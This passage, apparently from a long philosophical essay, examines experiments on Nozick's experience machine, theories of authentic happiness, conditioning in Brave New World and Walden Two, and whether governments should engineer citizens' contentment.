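Weijers tried to remove the status quo from the scenario altogether. His 2014 paper describes a stranger, Boris, who learns that he has spent half his life in an experience machine and half in reality without noticing the switches. Nearly all his most enjoyable experiences happened in the machine. He must now choose one permanently, and he will not remember choosing. Weijers asked students which would be best for Boris, ignoring the effects on anyone else, and about 55% of the 77 who answered picked the machine.

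That is nearly forty points higher than the 16% who accepted Nozick's machine. Weijers used intermediate versions to trace the difference. Tidying up the story while still asking people about their own lives added about 16 points. Asking about a stranger added about 12 more, and dividing the stranger's past equally between the machine and reality added another 12. In an earlier round with different students, 75 of 124 chose the machine for Boris when his past was divided, compared with 45 of 93 when he had always lived in reality.

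Status quo bias therefore seems to account for some of the refusals, but not for most of the change. Asking people to choose for a stranger may remove an irrational attachment to their own lives, as Weijers hoped. But it may also lead them to think mainly about comfort and forget the projects and friendships they would never overlook in their own case. Weijers cautiously concludes that the Boris story gives no strong evidence for or against mental state theories.

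### Friends and family

People who leave de Brigard's machine lose everyone they know, and so do people who enter Nozick's. Basil Smith argued in 2011 that this loss could explain the apparent status quo bias, which would then be perfectly rational. He also objected that de Brigard's groups were too small and consisted only of students, and that de Brigard gave too little information about how he ran the experiment. Smith surveyed a more varied group of people in two countries. When he stressed that leaving the machine meant starting again and making new friends, 71% chose to stay. He also wrote a version in which reality would contain re-creations of all the same people. Weijers accepts that Smith's results show the loss of relationships may have exaggerated the bias in de Brigard's study.

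Smith also made a more basic objection, that nobody filling in a questionnaire is in the position of someone who really has to choose. This is true, but it matters less than he thought, because the surveys are meant to test philosophers' armchair judgments, which are also made without facing a real machine.

Weijers followed up the point about relationships in a 2018 talk, *Experience Machine Experiments*. He asked 140 American adults online about a machine that serves one person at a time and supplies enhanced versions of that person's favourite people. He told them to ignore the effects on others, and 42% thought they should accept a permanent place. He then asked 101 others the same question, but added that all their friends and family had already gone into machines of their own and would be out of reach whatever the respondent chose. Of this group, 68% thought they should accept.

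Much of the reluctance, then, is about losing particular people. Weijers infers that reality is worth only about half as much without them. But this helps the hedonist less than it might seem to, because the first machine already offered the experience of being with those people, in improved form. Someone who turns it down because she would miss her real brother wants more than the experience of having a brother. Her reason is a version of Nozick's, applied to one part of reality she especially cares about. And 32% still refused when there was nobody left outside to stay for.

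In Weijers's first survey, people who were interested in virtual reality or had felt depressed during the past week were more likely to say they would plug in. These links disappeared in the second survey, and some could be chance, because he tested many traits without correcting for the number of them. The link with depression is at least plausible, since someone whose real life feels bad gives up less by leaving it.

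### When both lives are equally pleasant

Boris had nearly all his best experiences in the machine, so the students who sent him back may have valued reality but thought he would be giving up too much pleasure for it. In *Our Intuitions about the Experience Machine*, Rowland (2017) calls this position pleasure-weighted non-hedonism. On this view, living in reality is good for people in itself, but pleasure matters more, so a delightful illusion can be better than a dreary real life.

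To test this, Rowland rewrote the story so that Boris would be equally happy in either life. Half of his best experiences had happened in each life, the machine would never break down, and both lives would be new to him. Of 81 people recruited online, 73 chose the real life. Seven of the eight who chose the machine seem to have ticked the wrong box or thought the machine would be safer or more pleasant after all.

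Rowland concludes that the argument against hedonism survives. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy disagrees, mainly because the survey didn't let people answer that the two lives were equally good, which is what a hedonist ought to say. It argues that this mistake undermines the study. Rowland points out that all 73 respondents had to explain their choice, and only one wrote that it made no difference. Indifferent people should also have split roughly evenly between the two options, but the actual split was far from even.

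The Encyclopedia also objects, as it does to any comparison of equally pleasant lives, that a cautious hedonist would choose reality just in case. This objection is harder to dismiss, but most of Rowland's respondents wrote that reality matters in itself, which is not how a cautious hedonist would explain the choice. The study is fairly good evidence that people put some value on reality, though it can't show how much.

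In the other surveys, refusing the machine does mean giving something up. When the machine offers a far more enjoyable life and respondents are choosing for a stranger, they divide about evenly. Stevenson (2018), in *Experience Machines, Conflicting Intuitions and the Bipartite Characterization of Well-being*, argues that people making such judgments are calculating a trade-off, not directly expressing what they think has value. If so, a majority choosing the machine would not show that people accept hedonism, just as buying a cheap flight with a long stopover does not show that someone doesn't value comfort.

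Rowland also cites the gap between people's responses to de Brigard's prison and Monaco scenarios as a sign that they value both pleasure and reality. That part of the case is weak, because someone who cared only about pleasure would also prefer Monaco to prison.

These experiments show that refusal depends heavily on wording, and that status quo bias and the loss of friends each explain part of it. When people give up nothing by choosing reality, nearly everyone wants it. Even a larger sample could not show whether they are right to want it. A hedonist can accept all these percentages and explain the desire for reality, as Silverstein does, as a habit people acquired because deception usually ends badly. But a hedonist can no longer explain it entirely as a fear of change, because Rowland's Boris has to change his life whichever option he takes.

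### Are philosophers more reliable?

In 2018, Guido Löhr gave philosophers and laypeople several versions of the story to test whether philosophers follow the instructions better. The philosophers' answers were only slightly more consistent across versions than the laypeople's. Among those who chose reality, 46% of the philosophers and 39% of the laypeople gave reasons that ignored the terms of the story or added to them. One philosopher wrote, "I cannot ignore my husband and son". Löhr's categories are rather crude, and reluctance to leave one's family isn't obviously a mistake, but his results give no reason to trust philosophers' answers more than other people's.

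Philosophers agree with each other more. In David Bourget and David Chalmers's 2020 survey of the profession, 77% said they would not enter an experience machine. *The Folk Theory of Well-Being* (Bronsteen, Leiter and colleagues, 2024) reports that only 13% in the same survey accepted hedonism, while 53% accepted an objective list theory. The agreement may partly reflect what philosophers learn as students, since ethics textbooks have for decades presented the experience machine as a refutation of hedonism. Someone who has taught it that way for twenty years is unlikely to judge it without preconceptions.

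### From the machine to a pill

A machine that replaces the whole world is a poor substitute for soma, which mostly leaves people where they are. Frank Hindriks and Igor Douven used a closer comparison in 2018. They asked some people about a tank that would make their experiences almost exclusively pleasurable for the rest of their lives, and others about a daily pill that would have the same effect without long-term harm to their health. They also asked about a pill that improves a person's overall functioning, which is closer to what Walker recommends than to soma.

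The tank was accepted by 29% of people and the pleasure pill by 53%. Both offered the same amount of pleasure, so something else about the tank must put people off. The pill's familiarity may account for part of the difference, but it probably matters more that someone who takes the pill keeps her job, her friends and her true beliefs. People also seemed to care little whether the tank offered a gain or an escape. When Hindriks and Douven described it as a way to avoid a future of almost exclusively unpleasant experiences, 26% accepted, about the same as before.

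Slightly more than half of the respondents would take a drug that kept them happy for life, whatever happened to them, which suggests that the horror of soma is not universal. But 47% would refuse it even though it would leave them in full contact with reality, so they can't be objecting to illusion. Some may have doubted that any drug could be so safe. Others may have felt that they should not be cheerful at a funeral, which is the objection from fittingness. The percentages alone don't distinguish these groups.

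Accepting the pill is also different from wanting a government to give it to everyone. A person might take it herself but be appalled by a country in which nobody ever felt sad. Inglis came closer to this question in a 2021 study at a Chinese university, which described an imagined future where every sentient being is plugged into a machine that gives a constant high like heroin's, with no simulated world. Only 5.3% said this would be a good future that people should want to achieve.

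Of these studies, this one comes closest to the choice facing a happiness maximizer, and the responses were overwhelmingly negative. However, it doesn't isolate the value of happiness. Respondents may have found the machine boring or disgusting to imagine, and asking about everyone at once probably led them to judge whether the arrangement is moral as well as how well off its inhabitants are. People in this future also do nothing, whereas people on the strongest version of soma still play golf and see their friends. The 5.3% is probably a better guide to what people think of hedonium than to what they think of a happy population on a harmless drug.

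### Do people call a deluded person happy?

Some philosophers would deny that the citizens of the World State are happy. If ordinary speakers agreed, the Brave New World objection would rest partly on a misuse of the word "happiness", because a government that maximized happiness would have no reason to produce soma.

In 2019, Markus Kneer and Daniel Haybron asked people to rate a character much like the deceived businessman in a 1994 thought experiment by the philosopher Shelly Kagan. The man is cheerful and satisfied, but only because he doesn't know that his family and friends despise him. People rated him before and after they learned about the deception. How he felt largely determined their ratings, whether the question was about his happiness, his wellbeing or how good his life was. But learning of the deception lowered his ratings for "doing well" and for having a "good life" or an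 "enviable life" more than his ratings for happiness, so it seems that most people would call him happy but would not want to be him.

Jonathan Phillips, Joshua Knobe and colleagues found in several studies that people are less willing to call someone happy if that person is immoral, even if the person feels good. Academics who study happiness show the same tendency. In 2021, Yang, Knobe and Dunham found that moral character affected judgments of happiness but intelligence did not, so the effect isn't just a general reluctance to call unimpressive people happy.

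Kneer and Haybron (2024), in *The folk concept of the good life*, got different results from Phillips and Knobe. They asked respondents about people who mistreat members of another group with their own society's approval. For a large majority of respondents, bad character strongly reduced the rating of the person's life as a good one, but it had no effect on ratings of happiness or wellbeing. The results may differ because of the social approval or because of the questions. Either way, nobody in Mond's London has to be wicked to enjoy soma, so even Phillips and Knobe's findings give little reason to deny that its ordinary citizens are happy.

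Defenders of premise 1 therefore can't easily escape the objection by saying that soma produces no real happiness, because it apparently does in the ordinary sense of the word. They would do better to say that they mean something more demanding by "happiness" than most people do. The objector can say, as Kneer and Haybron's respondents seem to think, that a happy life can fall well short of an enviable one.

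None of this makes feelings unimportant. Bronsteen and colleagues asked 1,253 people how well life had gone for a man called Richard, who was a painter, an investor or a footballer. Each person read one description, which varied his happiness, his success or the extent to which he had wanted that career. These are the average ratings on a scale from 1 to 7:

| What varied | Low | Neutral | High |
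|---|---|---|---|
| Richard's happiness | 3.9 | 5.8 | 6.7 |
| His success | 5.4 | 5.9 | 6.7 |
| Whether he had wanted this career | 5.6 | 5.6 | 6.5 |

All three made a difference, which counts against the idea that ordinary people are hedonists, but being sad did Richard far more harm than being obscure or having wanted another career. A second study, with 1,128 people, set happiness against getting what one wants. One character, Jenny, is either happy teaching ballet in a small town but wishes she were famous in Paris, or is famous in Paris, as she always wished, but miserable. Across three such characters, the happy people who lacked what they wanted averaged 5.6, and the unhappy people who had it averaged 3.7.

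Bronsteen and colleagues point out that they can't be sure Jenny's misery was as extreme as her success, so the comparison isn't exact. They also used fame and professional achievement as their objective goods. Someone who thinks truth or friendship is good in itself may care very little about fame and could have given the same ratings.

In the first study, lifting Richard from sadness to a neutral mood raised his rating by 1.9 points, while lifting him from neutral to happy raised it by only 0.9. Going from average to great success raised it by about as much as that second gain, as did going from indifference about his career to having always wanted it. The scale stops at 7, which may hide some of the benefit at the top. But if these ratings are roughly right, people think a drug like soma would do far more for a person by ending misery than by making a contented person delighted, and they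 would expect the contented person to gain about as much from doing something well as from the drug.

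## The view that satisfaction must be the person's own

A Delta's pleasure in golf doesn't depend on any false belief, but it still seems wrong that technicians made him like it. People who object on this ground think satisfaction makes a life go well only if it is authentic, meaning that it is informed and rests on values the person came to hold autonomously.

### Sumner's theory of authentic happiness

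L. W. Sumner defends the best-known theory of this kind in *Welfare, happiness, and ethics* (1996). He starts from satisfaction with one's life as a whole, which includes both a judgment that life measures up to one's own standards and a feeling of fulfilment. He agrees with hedonists that something can make a person's life better or worse for them only if it affects their experience. In an earlier article, *Welfare, Happiness, and Pleasure* (1992), he used this point against desire theories, which imply that a person becomes better off whenever one of their wishes comes true, even if they never find out or have already died.

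Sumner then adds that satisfaction has to be informed, meaning that learning more would not change the person's assessment of their life. It also has to be autonomous, so it doesn't count if it comes from something like indoctrination or exploitation.

The information condition differs from Nozick's view that contact with reality is important whether or not anyone wants it. For Sumner, a false belief matters only if the person would mind it. If a businessman discovers that his family and partners have been deceiving him for years, Sumner's theory implies that his life went badly if he decides it was all a farce, but well if he says that they cheated him but he had a wonderful time. Petersen (2008), in *What is it for a Life to go Well (or Badly)?*, quotes Sumner as saying that "there is no right answer" about how someone in this position should react. Nozick would think that the second reaction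 was a mistake.

Sumner treats the experience machine in the same way. He thinks it would be too puritanical to insist that an evening in a safe machine is always worse than an evening in the real world. But people who learn that their achievements were a deception are usually hurt and angry, and he takes this as a sign that they cared about more than how things seemed. In his view, the machine is bad for them, though it may be fine for someone else. This fits de Brigard's survey results fairly well, since his students divided about evenly over whether to leave the machine for a rich life in Monaco.

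Deferring to people so completely causes problems. Bognar (2010), in *Authentic Happiness*, argues that Sumner's conditions lead him to an extreme form of subjectivism. Petersen objects that Sumner doesn't say which of a person's informed assessments is decisive. The businessman, for example, might be amused by the deception at sixty but distressed by it at seventy.

Petersen's best example concerns suffering. A stranger points a gun at your head, says he will kill you on the count of ten, counts to ten and walks away. The gun was a toy. You would not have been frightened if you had known, so your terror was uninformed. Sumner's theory apparently implies that it did not make you worse off, which is very hard to believe. Sumner could apply his conditions only to happiness and let all suffering count, but he would then have to explain why false beliefs matter for happiness and not for suffering.

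### Why conditioned people can pass the tests

Conditioning is the hardest case because conditioned people endorse their lives, and more information need not change their minds. Nobody in Mond's London hides how the system works. When Lenina Crowne, who works at the hatchery, says she is glad she isn't an Epsilon, her companion Henry Foster replies that if she were one, her conditioning would have made her just as thankful not to be a Beta or an Alpha. His reply doesn't make her any less glad. If something is wrong with her satisfaction, only the autonomy condition can explain what it is.

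Sumner introduced that condition because of a passage in which the economist Amartya Sen describes people who have adjusted to deprivation, such as a hopeless beggar and a dominated housewife. They take pleasure in small mercies and might say in a survey that they are fairly satisfied. Sumner thinks nobody ever gave them a chance to develop values of their own, but he doesn't accuse them of having the wrong values.

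He doesn't settle on a theory of autonomy, but he thinks the American philosopher John Christman has the most promising one. In a 1991 article, Christman proposed that whether a value is a person's own depends on how they acquired it. It is their own if they would not have resisted acquiring it had they been paying attention. If the process prevented reflection, as sleep-teaching does, the test is whether they would have resisted had they been able to reflect on it.

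This works well enough for adults. A novelist who discovers that a hypnotist secretly gave her a passion for accountancy would presumably have resisted. But it works badly for children, as Hawkins (2008) shows in *Well-Being, Autonomy, and the Horizon Problem* with a version of Sen's housewife. She imagines a girl with loving parents in a culture that expects women to be subservient. The parents forbid her to talk to neighbours who think otherwise, and send her to a school that teaches subservience every day and severely punishes girls for signs of independent thought. As an adult she is lonely, and she is malnourished because the men eat first, but she thinks this is how things should be.

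She trusted her parents and teachers, so she probably would not have resisted this education if she had thought about it at the time. Her subservience therefore passes the test. Resistance seems natural to Christman's readers because they already distrust one-sided teaching, but she had not yet learned to.

The same problem arises in Huxley's nursery. The Delta infants resist the electric shocks, but at eight months old they have no opinions about literature. Whether an infant would object to the conditioning if he could reflect on it depends on the values one imagines him having. He would object if given liberal values and accept it if given Mond's.

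Christman later put more weight on whether people feel alienated from a value once they know where it came from. Helmholtz, who has grown tired of writing slogans, may feel this alienation, but Lenina and most of the people she knows don't. On this version of the view, citizens count as more autonomous the more thoroughly the state conditions them.

Hawkins suggests another way to explain why the housewife is badly off. She would appreciate a healthier and freer life if she were living it and had values suited to it. This explanation seems right about her, but it also applies to life as an Epsilon, which she would appreciate too if she were living it and had values suited to it.

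### Skinner's defence of designed contentment

The American psychologist B. F. Skinner accepted this standard. In a passage reproduced in the B. F. Skinner Foundation's *The problem is to design a world which will be liked* (2022), he says that the designer of a world should try to please "those who live in it" and not "people as they now are". By that standard, a reader's horror at Mond's London would be irrelevant, because the reader doesn't live there.

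Skinner's 1948 novel *Walden Two* describes a small community that puts this into practice. Its founder, Frazier, explains to visitors that the community gets rid of emotions such as envy through ethical training, which children finish by the age of six. At three or four, each child gets a lollipop dusted with sugar, so that a single lick will show, and may eat it later if they haven't licked it. The children learn to put it out of sight and find something else to do. Later in the training, they come home tired and hungry from a long walk and have to stand for five minutes in front of steaming bowls of soup. Later still, a coin toss decides which half of them may sit down and eat while the others wait another five minutes.

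Castle, a visiting philosopher, says he would rather be put on the rack. But Frazier never punishes anyone, and he makes the exercises harder only as the children learn to cope with them. His training leaves children able to wait for dinner, while the Deltas' conditioning leaves them afraid of books. It is less clear that Frazier's children would really lose their envy. Even Burris, the sympathetic narrator, suspects that Frazier has not tested most of his methods and is relying on faith.

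Frazier's main defence is that every society shapes its children. He says society "attacks early, when the individual is helpless", but has always done the job badly, following traditional ideas of good conduct instead of experimenting. Skinner made the same argument more bluntly in his non-fiction. *Skinner's Utopia*, a 1971 Time article, reports his view that outside influences already control everyone, some of them haphazard and others the work of careless or selfish people. If so, children will be shaped whatever anyone chooses, and it seems perverse to prefer accident to careful planning.

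Skinner (1971), in *Beyond Freedom and Dignity*, also tried to explain why people object to planning. He thought people struggle for freedom to escape unpleasant treatment, such as the slave driver's whip, and that rewards don't provoke the same struggle. A worker who wants his wages feels free, even though his employer is controlling what he does. Skinner concluded that once the people in control have learned to use rewards, feeling free is a poor guide to whether one is free.

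This makes Skinner a less straightforward defender of engineered contentment than his critics often assumed. He discusses the saying that it is better to be a conscious slave than a happy one, and writes that a slavery so well designed "that it does not breed revolt is the real threat". He also warns that governments can use sport, gambling, alcohol and other drugs to keep people from leaving. But his complaint against the happy slave's master is that the slave will eventually suffer for it, so he would have no complaint if the slave never did. He also wasn't a happiness maximizer, since he judged a culture largely by whether it would survive.

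The American critic Joseph Wood Krutch attacked Skinner's novel in *Ignoble Utopias* (1954). According to *Introduction to B. F. Skinner*, he thought it described "the contented life led by inmates of an institution". This describes well what many readers dislike, but Skinner could answer that the inmates like it. The linguist Noam Chomsky criticized Skinner's theory instead. In a review on chomsky.info (1971), he asked what objection anyone could have to narrow and effective controls if freedom and dignity were merely relics of mystical belief. Skinner's reference to later suffering partly answers this, but it does not protect people whom a government can keep content for life.

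Skinner's argument from universal shaping also proves less than he thought. Every value has causes, but some causes may still be worse than others. A man may believe that it is raining because he looked out of the window, or because a hypnotist told him so. Both beliefs have causes, but only the first depends on the weather. Skinner has shown that critics of conditioning need to say which causes are bad, but not that they are unable to do so.

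### Conditioning and ordinary upbringing

In the fable that gives Jon Elster's *Sour Grapes* (1983) its title, a fox can't reach some grapes and decides that they are sour. Colburn (2011), in *Autonomy and adaptive preferences*, describes this sort of change as an unconscious altering of preferences to suit the available options. Elster, a Norwegian social theorist, contrasts it with character planning, in which people deliberately set out to change what they want. A runner who loses a leg, for example, might decide to learn to love chess, knowing why she is doing it. Her new desire is her own in a way that the fox's isn't. It also differs from a desire that someone else has planted for their own purposes, which Elster would call manipulation.

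By this standard, the World State manipulates its citizens, while an adult who takes one of Walker's pills after thinking it over is planning her character. But infants don't plan their own characters, so if a taste is authentic only when its owner chose to acquire it, the tastes ordinary parents instill in their infants are as inauthentic as those instilled by the hatchery.

Colburn (2015), in *Authenticity and the Third-Person Perspective*, suggests that a preference is authentic if it doesn't have a covert explanation, roughly one that works only as long as the person is unaware of it. The fox's preference has such an explanation, because he could hardly go on thinking the grapes were sour if he knew that he thought so only because he couldn't reach them. The account doesn't fit the Deltas, though, because their conditioning doesn't depend on secrecy. A man can know that someone gave him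 electric shocks next to a pile of books and still feel sick in a library, so his aversion seems to count as authentic.

Critics can't use planning to mark the difference either, because some parents plan their children's upbringing thoroughly. James Mill, with encouragement from Bentham, raised his son John Stuart to carry on the utilitarian cause. The *Routledge Philosophy Guidebook to Mill on Utilitarianism* recounts that it hurt Mill to be called a "manufactured man" later in life. But one of his father's main aims was to enable him to think for himself, and he did. After his breakdown at twenty, he began to stress individuality and self-culture, and he revised much of what his father had taught him.

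Mill could use his education to criticize it, but a Delta can't do the same with his conditioning, because hating books takes away one of the best means of reconsidering that hatred. A good upbringing leaves people able to examine and change what it gave them, which seems the most defensible way to distinguish it from conditioning. This distinction also explains why Frazier's lollipops are less sinister than they look, since a child who has learned self-control can use it for purposes Frazier never intended.

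But this is a difference of degree, and some families also limit a child's chance to revise her values. The girl in Hawkins's example had less chance to do so than Mill did, although loving parents raised her. In 1972 the US Supreme Court let Amish parents take their children out of school after the eighth grade. The philosopher Joel Feinberg later argued that children have a right to an "open future", which such parents may be closing off. Anyone who condemns Mond's nursery for narrowing its children's options must be prepared to criticize some real communities too.

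Liberals tend to avoid this subject. *Child in the Moral Order* argues that they allow paternalism toward children but forbid it toward adults, which puts "enormous philosophical weight" on a distinction they leave unexamined. A state that finishes conditioning children by the age of six, as Frazier does, would never need to interfere with them as adults.

The strongest version of Huxley's society, in which treatment is painless and citizens have normal intelligence, might meet the requirement. Suppose its citizens can read anything and are capable of changing their values, but never do because they are never dissatisfied enough to try. One could say they have an ability but no occasion to use it. That sounds like a loss, but it is much less obvious that their satisfaction is not their own.

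### Whether an Epsilon has a complaint

It is hard to see how the hatchery made an Epsilon worse off by creating him, though he might seem to have the strongest complaint of anyone in *Brave New World*. He likes his life, and without the hatchery he would never have existed. The same difficulty arises for anyone whose life is worth living and who would otherwise never have existed. Parfit called this the non-identity problem.

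This defence mostly fails for Huxley's Epsilons. The technicians deprive a growing embryo of oxygen, and with enough oxygen the same embryo would have become a more capable man. They have injured him, and his cheerfulness doesn't change that, just as a child's smiles don't excuse a surgeon who damaged the child's brain. The defence doesn't cover sleep-teaching either, because Lenina would still have existed without it.

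But a state could avoid injuring anyone by selecting eggs that would grow into Epsilons even with the best care. Choosing other eggs would have produced different people, so no particular Epsilon could have had a better life. Parfit thought that it can be worse to create a badly off person than a better off one in his place, even if nobody is harmed. This counts against creating Epsilons only if they are badly off. A happiness maximizer would find that Epsilons are the most contented people in London and create more of them.

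Sumner's theory ought to prevent this, but it may make things worse. Petersen explains that the information and autonomy conditions apply only to those capable of meeting them. The pleasures of animals and small children count as they are, which is sensible, since a dog's happiness matters even though the dog has never examined its values. But an Epsilon might be too stunted to form values of his own. His contentment would then count in full, while that of a Beta, who could have been autonomous but wasn't allowed to be, would not. Taken literally, the theory implies that a government could raise its citizens' wellbeing by making them unable to form their own values.

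Sumner could reply that the conditions apply to anyone who would have been capable of autonomy if the state had left him alone. This covers the embryo that technicians starved of oxygen, but not the Epsilon from a selected egg, who never had that capacity. An objective list theorist can still say that this Epsilon lacks knowledge and achievement. One can also object to people who create a man to fill a job, without claiming that they harmed him. It is easier to show that these technicians behave badly than that the Epsilon has a grievance.

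### Prozac and the real self

Adults who take a mood drug raise a different question, because they have an earlier self to compare with their new one. In *Listening to Prozac* (1993), Peter Kramer, the psychiatrist who treated Sally, describes a patient he calls Tess. She had grown up poor, with an alcoholic father and a depressed mother, and had looked after her younger siblings. On Prozac she became confident and sociable. Some months after she stopped taking it, she told Kramer that she was slipping and said, "I'm not myself."

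Kramer noticed that this was an odd thing to say, because Tess had been in something like her unmedicated state for nearly her whole life. She evidently thought that her real self was the one that had emerged only recently, on the drug. She was also unusually lucky in how well it worked, since the average benefit of antidepressants in trials is modest.

Carl Elliott, an American bioethicist, was not reassured by stories like this. He imagines an accountant in Downers Grove, Illinois, who looks at his lawn mower and his house in the suburbs and wonders whether this is all there is. A psychiatrist might cheer him up with Prozac. Elliott thinks this might miss the point, since the accountant may be right to feel alienated from his life. He also worries that a personality that comes from a drug isn't really the patient's, even if it is an improvement.

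David DeGrazia, an American philosopher, takes the opposite view. He describes a woman called Marina, who isn't ill but wants to be more outgoing and less of a perfectionist. She has thought about what sort of person she would like to be, and asks for Prozac to help her become that person. DeGrazia thinks that people partly create themselves, rather than having a fixed self that they must either discover or betray. In his view, a change that Marina has chosen for her own reasons is authentic whether she makes it through therapy or Prozac.

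DeGrazia seems right about Marina. If she had spent three years in therapy to become more outgoing, hardly anyone would say the result wasn't her. Hawkins also gives a reason to doubt Elliott's respect for the personality one already has. She describes a version of Quoyle, a character from an Annie Proulx novel, who is unusually sensitive to rejection, a trait Kramer discusses. Quoyle's parents admire handsome, assertive people. He adopts their standard because he can't bear their disapproval, fails to meet it, and comes to think he is worthless. Nobody has indoctrinated him, and a tougher child in the same family would have been fine, so his low opinion of himself comes partly from his own nature. It is about as authentic as an attitude can be, but he would be much better off without it.

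Elliott is more persuasive about the accountant. DeGrazia could let the man take the drug if he wants it, but wanting it doesn't show that his mood was the problem. Neither can rely only on how patients feel afterwards, because a drug that makes people confident may also make them confident that they are now their real selves. Soma could no doubt do the same.

Marina's case is convincing because she made the decision before the drug could influence it. Citizens of the World State, however, come to soma after years of sleep-teaching in praise of it, so they have no earlier, unconditioned choice to appeal to. A state that kept the drug but gave up the sleep-teaching would be harder to criticize on these grounds.

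### Soma and the moksha-medicine

Huxley accepted some drugs, and even some conditioning. His last novel, *Island* (1962), describes a good society on the island of Pala, where people take a mushroom drug called the moksha-medicine, after a Sanskrit word for liberation. Young Palanese first take it as part of an initiation, after a dangerous rock climb, and older people take it from time to time.

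Soma takes people away from whatever is bothering them, while the moksha-medicine is supposed to make them pay attention, sometimes to unpleasant things. When Will Farnaby, a cynical English journalist, tries it at the end of the book, he feels a luminous bliss, then watches in horror as insects devour each other. The Palanese expect people to bring something from these experiences back into their ordinary lives, whereas a clerk in London who takes soma expects to go back to exactly the life he left.

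The Palanese also condition their babies. While a mother feeds and strokes her child, she brings it into contact with an animal or another person and repeats the word "good", so that it will grow up friendly and trusting. One character cheerfully compares this to Pavlov's experiments. The Palanese also identify boys who seem likely to become delinquents and give them pills.

So Huxley's good society and his bad one use many of the same methods. The Palanese methods seem better partly because they make children more open to the world, while the nurses in London make the Deltas afraid of it. This supports the idea that a conditioned attitude should be judged by how much the person can do with it afterwards. Huxley may also simply have approved of trust and disapproved of consumerism. A Palanese child has no more say in its friendliness than a Delta has in his love of golf, so Huxley's approval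 of that friendliness doesn't show that it is the child's own.

### What governments should do about inauthentic happiness

Even if inauthentic satisfaction is worth less, it isn't obvious what a government should do about it. Van der Rijt (2013), in *Public Policy and the Conditional Value of Happiness*, points out that people of almost every political persuasion think happiness is good in itself, but usually only on some condition. He considers three conditions: that the happiness is a fitting response to the world, that it is authentic, and that the person deserves it. Each condition divides people into four groups, according to whether they are happy and whether they meet it. The recommendations are roughly as follows.

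| Case | Fittingness | Authenticity | Merit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy, condition met | Leave the person alone | Leave the person alone | Leave the person alone |
| Happy, condition not met | Give the person something to be happy about | Provide information and education, even if satisfaction falls | Do nothing to protect the happiness, and perhaps reduce it |
| Unhappy, condition met | Treat the mood | Change the things the person objects to | Help by whatever means work |
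| Unhappy, condition not met | Improve the circumstances | Correct false beliefs or undo manipulation | Leave the person unhappy |

For unhappy people, the label "condition met" applies if the facts would warrant happiness, if their dissatisfaction is informed and their own, or if they deserve to be happy.

The conditions often have different implications for the same person. Lenina is kind enough, does her job, and has friends and plenty of leisure to be happy about. Someone who cares about fittingness or merit would probably leave her alone, while someone who cares about authenticity would want to give her an education that might make her miserable. Elliott's accountant is informed and unhappy, though his circumstances are comfortable. The fittingness condition supports giving him the drug if comfort is a good enough reason to be happy, but the authenticity condition supports helping him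 find another life. A contented swindler who knows exactly what he is and likes it fully satisfies the authenticity condition, but few people who believe in merit would want taxes spent on keeping him happy.

Van der Rijt concludes that policies that promote happiness for its own sake will always be highly controversial, however good the research behind them. Governments can still have other reasons to care about happiness, for instance if happy people need less medical care. But they can't assume that people who agree happiness is good also agree on what to do about it.

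The three conditions probably do not always conflict. All three support treating a woman who has a good job and a loving family, has harmed nobody, and wants to be rid of a depression that stops her from enjoying any of it. Much wellbeing policy concerns people like her. The conditions conflict more over people who are already happy. Merit alone gives no reason to refuse soma to anyone who deserves it, and fittingness gives little reason to disturb a conditioned golfer.

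Authenticity gives a reason to disturb him, but a government that acted on it would need officials to decide which citizens' values were really their own. The available tests tend to pass anyone who was conditioned thoroughly enough. If the officials relied on their own judgment instead, they would be educating contented people out of their contentment because they disapproved of its source. Those people would include the Amish as well as people raised in Frazier's nursery.

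## The view that no authority should control people's moods

Some critics of engineered contentment object mainly to the power it would give officials over people's moods, however good the happiness may be for those who have it. Officials who decided how cheerful everyone should be would have alarming power even if they always decided correctly, as would officials who decided which citizens' values were authentic.

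In *Happiness and Politics*, Landes (2013) disagrees with the common argument for happiness policy that because happiness matters most in people's lives, it should matter most to governments. He argues that perhaps nothing is as important to people as the meaning of life, but it doesn't follow that the state should promote a particular answer. The state can give people the means to look for their own, and he thinks the least controversial happiness policy would do much the same.

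The essay *Solving Happiness* connects this caution with the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued in 1958 that reasonable people disagree about the good life and that governments should mainly protect them from interference. But this disagreement is a weak argument against soma, because a state that can condition its citizens can also end the disagreement. Almost everyone in Mond's London has the same idea of the good life, so a liberal has to object to the power that produced this agreement.

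### Huxley on loving servitude

In the foreword he added to the novel in 1946, Huxley predicted that dictators would give up clubs and firing squads as inefficient, since people who "love their servitude" would be easier to govern. He expected governments to fund research into what they would call "the problem of happiness" on the scale of the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb. Besides economic security, they would need better techniques of suggestion, a drug more pleasant and less harmful than gin or heroin, and eventually eugenics. They would also need a science of human differences to put everyone in the right job, because he thought misfits have dangerous thoughts and spread their discontent.

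Huxley returned to soma in *Brave New World Revisited* (1958), where he calls the soma habit a political institution and the daily ration an insurance against unrest and subversive ideas. He mentions the users' delight only in brackets. He also imagines how a dictator would use various drugs. Pharmacists would push stimulants in a national crisis. Between crises, when alert subjects could cause the dictator trouble, they would recommend tranquillizers and drugs that cause visions.

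A ruler who wanted to maximize happiness would use drugs differently from Mond, who puts stability first. Such a ruler would choose whichever drugs made people happiest over a lifetime, and would accept some unrest if that made them happier still. But a ruler like Mond could use the same drugs to keep order. If a sincere maximizer builds the factories and gets people used to taking the drugs, whoever governs next inherits both the factories and the habit.

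Huxley accepted that a society could have a common purpose. He said that if he rewrote the novel, he would add a community of exiles who put the goal of knowing God above the greatest happiness. Its politics would be cooperative and its economy decentralized, so presumably nobody in it would be powerful enough to impose that goal on the rest.

### What discontent tells a government

Huxley also worried that tranquillizers might keep people from "giving enough trouble", both to their rulers and to themselves. He thought people sometimes ought to be tense. At a symposium on meprobamate, a tranquillizer sold as Miltown, he heard a biochemist joke that Washington should give the Soviet people fifty billion free doses. Huxley took the joke seriously because he doubted that a tranquillized population would win a contest against a population whose government kept it constantly stimulated.

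The worry applies to well-meaning governments too. Suppose a health ministry closes village clinics and sends everyone to a hospital forty miles away, without noticing that the buses don't run on the days when the hospital sees children. Ordinarily, the local paper would print letters from furious parents, and the ministry would change the clinic days. But suppose the government also keeps everyone on a drug that holds their mood at 8 out of 10. Parents who miss an appointment stay cheerful and don't complain. The ministry sees that people are as happy as ever and concludes that the closures went well. It discovers its mistake when children start dying, if someone is keeping track of the deaths.

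A happiness maximizer would want to avoid this mistake, since a child who dies loses decades of happiness. It could try to replace complaints with statistics on deaths, missed appointments and bus times. That would help, but officials choose what to measure, and complaints are useful largely because they reveal problems no official thought of. Complaints also put pressure on officials, who often know about a problem but leave it alone until enough voters are angry.

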